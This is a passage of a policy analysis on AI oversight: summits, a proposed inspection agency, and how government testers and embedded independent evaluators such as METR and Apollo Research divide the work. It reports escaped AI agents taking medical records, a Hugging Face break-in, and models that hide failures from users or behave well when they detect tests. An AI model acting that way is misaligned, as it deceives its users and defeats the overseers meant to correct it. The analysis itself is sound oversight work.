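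The treaty does not mention misalignment. Like the EU AI Act, it exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, but it removes the exemption when testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which the Act does not do. A test in which an agent escaped and took patients' medical records would probably lose the exemption. The EU could borrow this wording to close the gap in its own law.

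### The summits after Seoul

The later summits gave less attention to safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration is voluntary and mainly concerns access to AI, skills and economic growth. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in 2027.

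The declaration won broad support partly because it required less. If it had required outside tests before release, it would probably have lost the support of at least one of the three governments.

#### Which agreements changed anything

The most effective summit agreement is probably the promise that 16 AI companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, documents describing how they will manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 then made such frameworks part of legal compliance. Some companies had frameworks before Seoul, so the summit did not cause all of this, but it gave the others a deadline and legislators something to copy. The Bletchley summit also had lasting results, including early testing agreements and the Safety Report.

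The Safety Report's influence is harder to trace. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's Code, so some of the same thinking entered European rules through him. His role is evidence that the scientists have influence, but it doesn't show that the report itself changed a decision.

The other efforts have had less visible effect. The OECD's questionnaire led companies to write down their practices in one place, but there is no clear evidence that any of them changed those practices. The Paris and New Delhi texts remained only statements. The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents within weeks of the UN brief, but it already had the legal power and good reason to do so.

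Nobody can check whether a government has kept a promise to make AI trustworthy. The Seoul promise worked better because it named the companies, the document they had to produce and the date, so anyone could check whether they had kept it.

### A stronger international agency

Several proposals go further and would create an agency with power to inspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would certify that the regulation was good enough. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced AI chips. This would give the agency a strong sanction without requiring it to punish companies itself.

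An agency could help with a problem that no country can solve alone. The UN brief notes that a failure in one country can spread to others, and that each company or government sees too few failures to spot every new pattern. If AI agents in ten countries failed in the same way a total of 20 times, each government would see about two cases and might treat them as accidents. An agency that saw all 20 would recognise a fault in how developers train agents. Inspections could also reduce the pressure to race, because a government may be willing to slow its own developers if it can confirm that a rival has slowed down too.

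The main technical objection is that inspectors would not know what to measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how much must not go missing. Alignment has no comparable measure, and a model may behave well because it detects the inspection. An agency could instead count chips and limit the computing power used for training. But if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability sixfold each year, after three years a developer would need only 1/216 as much. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and would eventually have to inspect universities and small companies.

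The political objection is at least as serious. The United States and China would have to let foreign inspectors examine systems that both consider vital to their security. The United States has opposed even a UN panel that only writes reports. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests the two countries are moving further apart. If either refused to join, the agency could still help its other members, but it could not assure them that the race had slowed.

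Supporters can reply that the IAEA began in 1957, when the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals. That precedent shows rivals can agree on inspections when both fear the spread of a weapon. The timing is less encouraging, because the agency opened almost four years after President Eisenhower proposed it and needed many more years to develop strong inspections.

An international body that collects incident reports would be a more realistic start. It would not need a measure of alignment or access to unreleased models, and it could begin with the governments willing to join. The main difficulty would be getting companies to report honestly when regulators might use the reports against them. American aviation handles this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report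 their own unintentional violations, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI version would need similar limits so that a developer could not escape responsibility for a serious break-in by reporting it first.

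## Dividing the work between governments and independent organisations

Since October 2026, METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, has had six staff in Anthropic's offices who use the company's internal tools. This gives them more insight into an AI company than any other outsiders have. No government tester has announced similar access, and only the EU AI Office could legally demand anything like it. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic can remove confidential evidence from METR's reports.

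### Who the independent evaluators are

METR split off from the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, in late 2023. It tests models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and examines how companies manage their own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR its most capable internal models.

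Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies behaviour such as deception and builds tools for analysing what agents did. The company Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

Until recently, these groups mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model alone.

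### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The METR staff have Anthropic equipment and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

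OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four evaluators. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. EconoTimes' account of the Anthropic terms mentions no right to delay.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company manages them | Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them |
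| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of its monitors planned | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
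| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal activity | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |

These terms are better than those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved evaluators' publications, and its contracts counted the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

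But OpenAI's evaluators have less access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz also says that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak form of outside scrutiny.

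#### Access and redaction

METR published its first high-access assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

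Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

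Anthropic had more control under an older agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could have vetoed the METR review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. This is probably because the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more secrets, so the company has more to redact. Anyone negotiating for better access should therefore negotiate the right to publish at the same time.

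### How public and independent bodies compare

| | Public bodies | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The EU AI Office can demand information, fine companies and order a model's withdrawal. UK AISI and CAISSI have no such powers | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary in Britain and the US. The EU has a legal right to access but has announced no use of it | Voluntary, but METR's access at Anthropic is the deepest that any outside tester has announced |
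| Access to secrets | Classified intelligence, but often few company records | Company records, but generally no classified intelligence |
| Money | About $10 million a year for CAISSI and $80 million for UK AISI | Varies widely. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months |
| Freedom to publish | Varies. UK AISI reports on American models, while CAISSI has published no assessment of one since June 2026 | Broad for conclusions, but companies can redact evidence |
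| Exposure to politics | High | Lower, though the Federal Trade Commission is investigating METR |
| Exposure to company pressure | Moderate, because access is mostly voluntary and governments want investment | High, because a company can end access |
| Speed | Weeks with an existing agreement, but months for a regulator's formal process | Weeks to months |
| Share of effort on alignment | Small at most bodies. UK AISI does more than most | Large at METR and Apollo Research |

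A rough count of titles shows the difference in alignment work. Seven of the 14 updates that METR lists between February and early November 2026 dealt with misaligned behaviour or with monitoring for it. The share on UK AISI's blog was under a quarter, even counting related posts.

Independent groups can also have more money than a government institute. METR raised $71 million in commitments, about seven times CAISI's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years. Placing six people at each of the five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI would take 30 staff and, at $300,000 each, cost $9 million a year. That is nearly all of CAISI's budget but about an eighth of what METR raised.

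Independent groups have a harder time keeping secrets safe. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a group that holds several companies' secrets will attract more capable attackers, including foreign intelligence services.

### The case for government testers

A company can end a voluntary testing arrangement as soon as the results embarrass it. A government can pass a law to prevent this, and it can act on what its testers find. It can also give its testers intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that it would not share with a non-profit. Voters, who have no say in who runs a non-profit such as METR, can remove a government that does this work badly.

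The main objection is that politicians can silence government testers, as the White House did when it halted CAISSI's public reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for any US agency to provide neutral technical oversight. After *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

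Supporters of government testing can reply that the problem is how the US set up its centre. UK AISI still publishes unwelcome findings, and Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of every assessment within 90 days. After *Slaughter*, that requirement may protect the centre better than a fixed term for its director would. This is a good reply, but Congress has not passed such a law, and UK AISI has no such protection either.

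### The case for independent evaluators

Independent groups have been willing to contradict a company in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Among other faults, the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim, but because of other evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

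When a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, began testing OpenAI's internal monitors, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a scientific reason to value freedom to publish. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it is too early for outsiders to "verify" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. In Cotra's view, investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in a company could help set standards, and readers could judge whether the evaluators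 were any good.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be a conflict of interest.

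METR has some protection against such influence. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used free tokens the company provided. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it. A company that expelled its evaluators would also look as if it had something to hide.

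Gyges is still right about authority, because embarrassment deters only a company that cares about its reputation. The redactions also weaken Cotra's case, because if outsiders can't see the most important evidence, they can't tell whether METR interpreted it well. Independent groups aren't free from politics either. A Federal Trade Commission investigation could consume a small non-profit's time and money even if it found nothing wrong.

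### The case for accreditation

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that government organise independent evaluation instead of doing all the testing itself. Congress would set up a federal clearinghouse to oversee private AI auditors and accredit those that met minimum standards. Developers that joined would pay fees to fund the work, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to them.

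The choice of auditor may be the most valuable part of the plan. Suppose there are five auditors, each with an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault in a model. If the clearinghouse picks one at random, the fault goes unnoticed 20% of the time. If the developer can tell in advance who would miss it, it can find at least one such auditor with a probability of

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%.

Real developers can't predict this as well, but they can learn which auditors are lenient. Listed companies in the US choose and pay their own financial auditors, so the proposal is stricter than ordinary auditing in this respect.

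However, an accreditor needs to be able to recognise good work, and nobody has a settled method for measuring alignment. Accreditation could give official approval to weak tests and make them hard to replace. Joining would also be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

The clearinghouse could avoid the first problem by accrediting evaluators based on how they work and letting them choose the tests. It could check their expertise, security, conflicts of interest and right to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard for evaluators' operating conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its work at OpenAI. To deal with developers that don't take part, the government could buy AI systems only from companies that accept an assigned auditor. Political interference would still be possible, but assigning auditors by lottery would give officials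 less opportunity for it.

This is the best of the three options for routine alignment work, because the evaluators could keep their expertise without depending on a company to select them. It would work only if developers also had to open their records. By 15 December, Anthropic plans to publish its own ideas for government support of embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. Anthropic's experience will be useful, but the company has an interest in who examines it and on what terms.

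### One unreleased model in three jurisdictions

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model on 1 March. The model is excellent at hacking, and it hides a failure from its user in 2% of long tasks. The developer has given METR the same terms that Anthropic has.

METR's staff can study a model during training and internal use, so they may find hidden failures months before launch. They can publish their conclusions, subject to the developer's redactions, but they can't delay the release. Under Transluce's terms with OpenAI, an evaluator could not publish anything about a model while OpenAI used it only internally.

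In January the developer asks the US government whether the model falls under its voluntary framework. The agencies led by the National Security Agency run their classified hacking tests, and the model passes the threshold. CAISSI may also test it, perhaps with the model's safeguards off. Neither the agencies nor CAISSI has to look for hidden failures, and the public probably won't see their results. They can't formally block the release, but the Commerce Department could threaten export controls like those it used against Fable 5. If officials ask the developer to wait, it will probably agree.

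UK AISI also has access by agreement but may have to wait for the American review. If its testers get only the last week of February, they may have time for 50 runs. The chance that they see the model hide a failure at least once is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%,

compared with 99.8% for 300 runs. Both figures are too high if the model recognises the tests. UK AISI could publish what it found but could not stop the launch.

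The EU AI Office learns that the model exists when the developer reports passing the compute threshold. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, the Office also receives the model's safety report around the time of release. Once the model is on sale in Europe, the Office can use its full powers, up to ordering the model's withdrawal. The Office must protect trade secrets, so it could publish only part of what it learned. Its first case could take months.

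The launch will therefore probably go ahead on 1 March unless American officials object to the model's hacking ability. METR and UK AISI may already know about the hidden failures, but only the EU AI Office has clear legal power to act on them. By the time it acts, Europeans may have been using the model for months.

### Which tasks suit which body

- **Tests that need classified knowledge**, such as those on nuclear weapons or foreign hacking, belong with government. Private experts can help to write the unclassified parts.
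- **Studies of training and internal use** suit embedded independent evaluators, preferably with a legal right to stay.
- **Alignment evaluations of finished models** need both kinds of body. A national institute and an independent group that run separate tests can expose each other's mistakes.
- **Incident investigations** can start with independent groups, which move quickly. METR published its Hugging Face report in August, while the EU AI Office sent its formal questions about the break-ins in October. A regulator is still needed if the company refuses to hand over records.
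- **Decisions to block or recall a model** belong with a regulator or a court, because no private group should have that power.
- **Accreditation and the assignment of auditors** suit a public body that neither tests models nor promotes the industry.

Some of the work has no suitable body to do it. None of the organisations compared here has clear legal power to make a developer stop using a dangerous model internally. Nobody regularly compares internal models across the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four developers over one month and did not include xAI or the Chinese companies.

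The public also has no independent way to check what a company redacts. OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's full report, but that committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Governments could provide an independent check at low cost by having a small public office read the unredacted reports and state whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusions.
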